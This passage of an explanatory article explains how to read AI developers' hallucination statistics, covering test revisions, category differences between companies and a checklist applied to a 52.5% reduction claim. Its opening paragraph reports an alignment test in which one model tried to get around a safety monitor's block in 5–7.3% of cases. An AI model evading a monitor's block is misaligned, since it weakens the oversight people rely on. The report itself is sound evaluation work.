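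OpenAI handled a change to its alignment tests better. It kept the original results, noted that it had updated some of the tests, and added an appendix with results for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the new versions. One test measured how often a model tried to get around a safety monitor's block. Sol's rate was 5% on the original version and 7.3% on the updated one, while Astra's was zero on both. Readers can see how much the update changed Sol's result and can compare later models fairly against these figures.

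Unlike the card, the launch page for Astra had no change log, so Forlini had to compare archived copies to find the changed hallucination rates.

Publication dates also need checking. The web version of the o3 card is dated March 1, 2024, more than a year before the model's release, so sorting the cards by printed date would put o3 in the wrong place.

### Anthropic's categories

Anthropic divides the subject differently, testing "factual hallucinations" and "input hallucinations" separately, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview. The second category presumably covers false statements about material the user should have supplied, such as a missing file. Anthropic also tests whether the model goes along with a false premise in the question.

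OpenAI put its missing-image test under "deception", so its hallucination rate excludes a failure that Anthropic may count as a hallucination. Readers should therefore not compare the two companies' totals. Separate rates for each kind of failure are more informative than a single total. An independent test such as AA-Omniscience is safer for comparing developers, including Google, because one tester gives every model the same questions.

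### A checklist for "hallucinates X% less"

On May 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant as the default ChatGPT model. According to AI Tools Verified (2026), OpenAI claims the model produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in internal tests. The table applies seven questions to that claim.

| Question | Answer for the 52.5% claim |
|---|---|
| Which model is the comparison, and did both take the same test? | GPT-5.3 Instant, on the same kind of prompts; the claim does not specify which version |
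| Which prompts, and who chose them? | High-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, from OpenAI's own test set |
| What are the two rates behind the percentage? | Not in the claim |
| Is it a share of claims or a number of claims? | The wording, "fewer hallucinated claims", allows either |
| Did the new model give shorter answers or decline more often? | Not in the claim |
| Were browsing and reasoning settings the same? | Not in the claim |
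| Who graded the answers, and how large is the margin of error? | Not in the claim |

According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI published a detailed methodology on its blog, so a reader can look there for the missing answers, most importantly the two underlying rates. A fall from 20% to 9.5% and a fall from 2% to 0.95% are both reductions of 52.5%, but the first means 105 fewer false claims per thousand and the second about 10 fewer.

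Answer length could also account for much of the reduction. If the older model made 20 claims per answer and 5% were false, each answer contained one false claim on average. If the newer model made 12 claims per answer and 4% were false, the average was 0.48. The number of false claims per answer would have fallen by 52%, but the share of claims that were false would have fallen by only 20%. Answer lengths do change this much. On HealthBench, GPT-6 Sol's answers averaged 977 characters, compared with 1,764 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

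OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged. Testing on earlier models' failures tends to favour a new model, yet the reduction was smaller than on the high-stakes prompts. The flagged conversations may be harder for both models. Either way, the improvement depends on the prompts, so the 52.5% reduction on high-stakes prompts is not a general figure. That result is reasonable evidence that GPT-5.5 Instant made fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial questions like those OpenAI tested. It does not show that any particular answer is half as likely to be wrong, and it cannot extend the series of rates from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, which came from different prompts and models.
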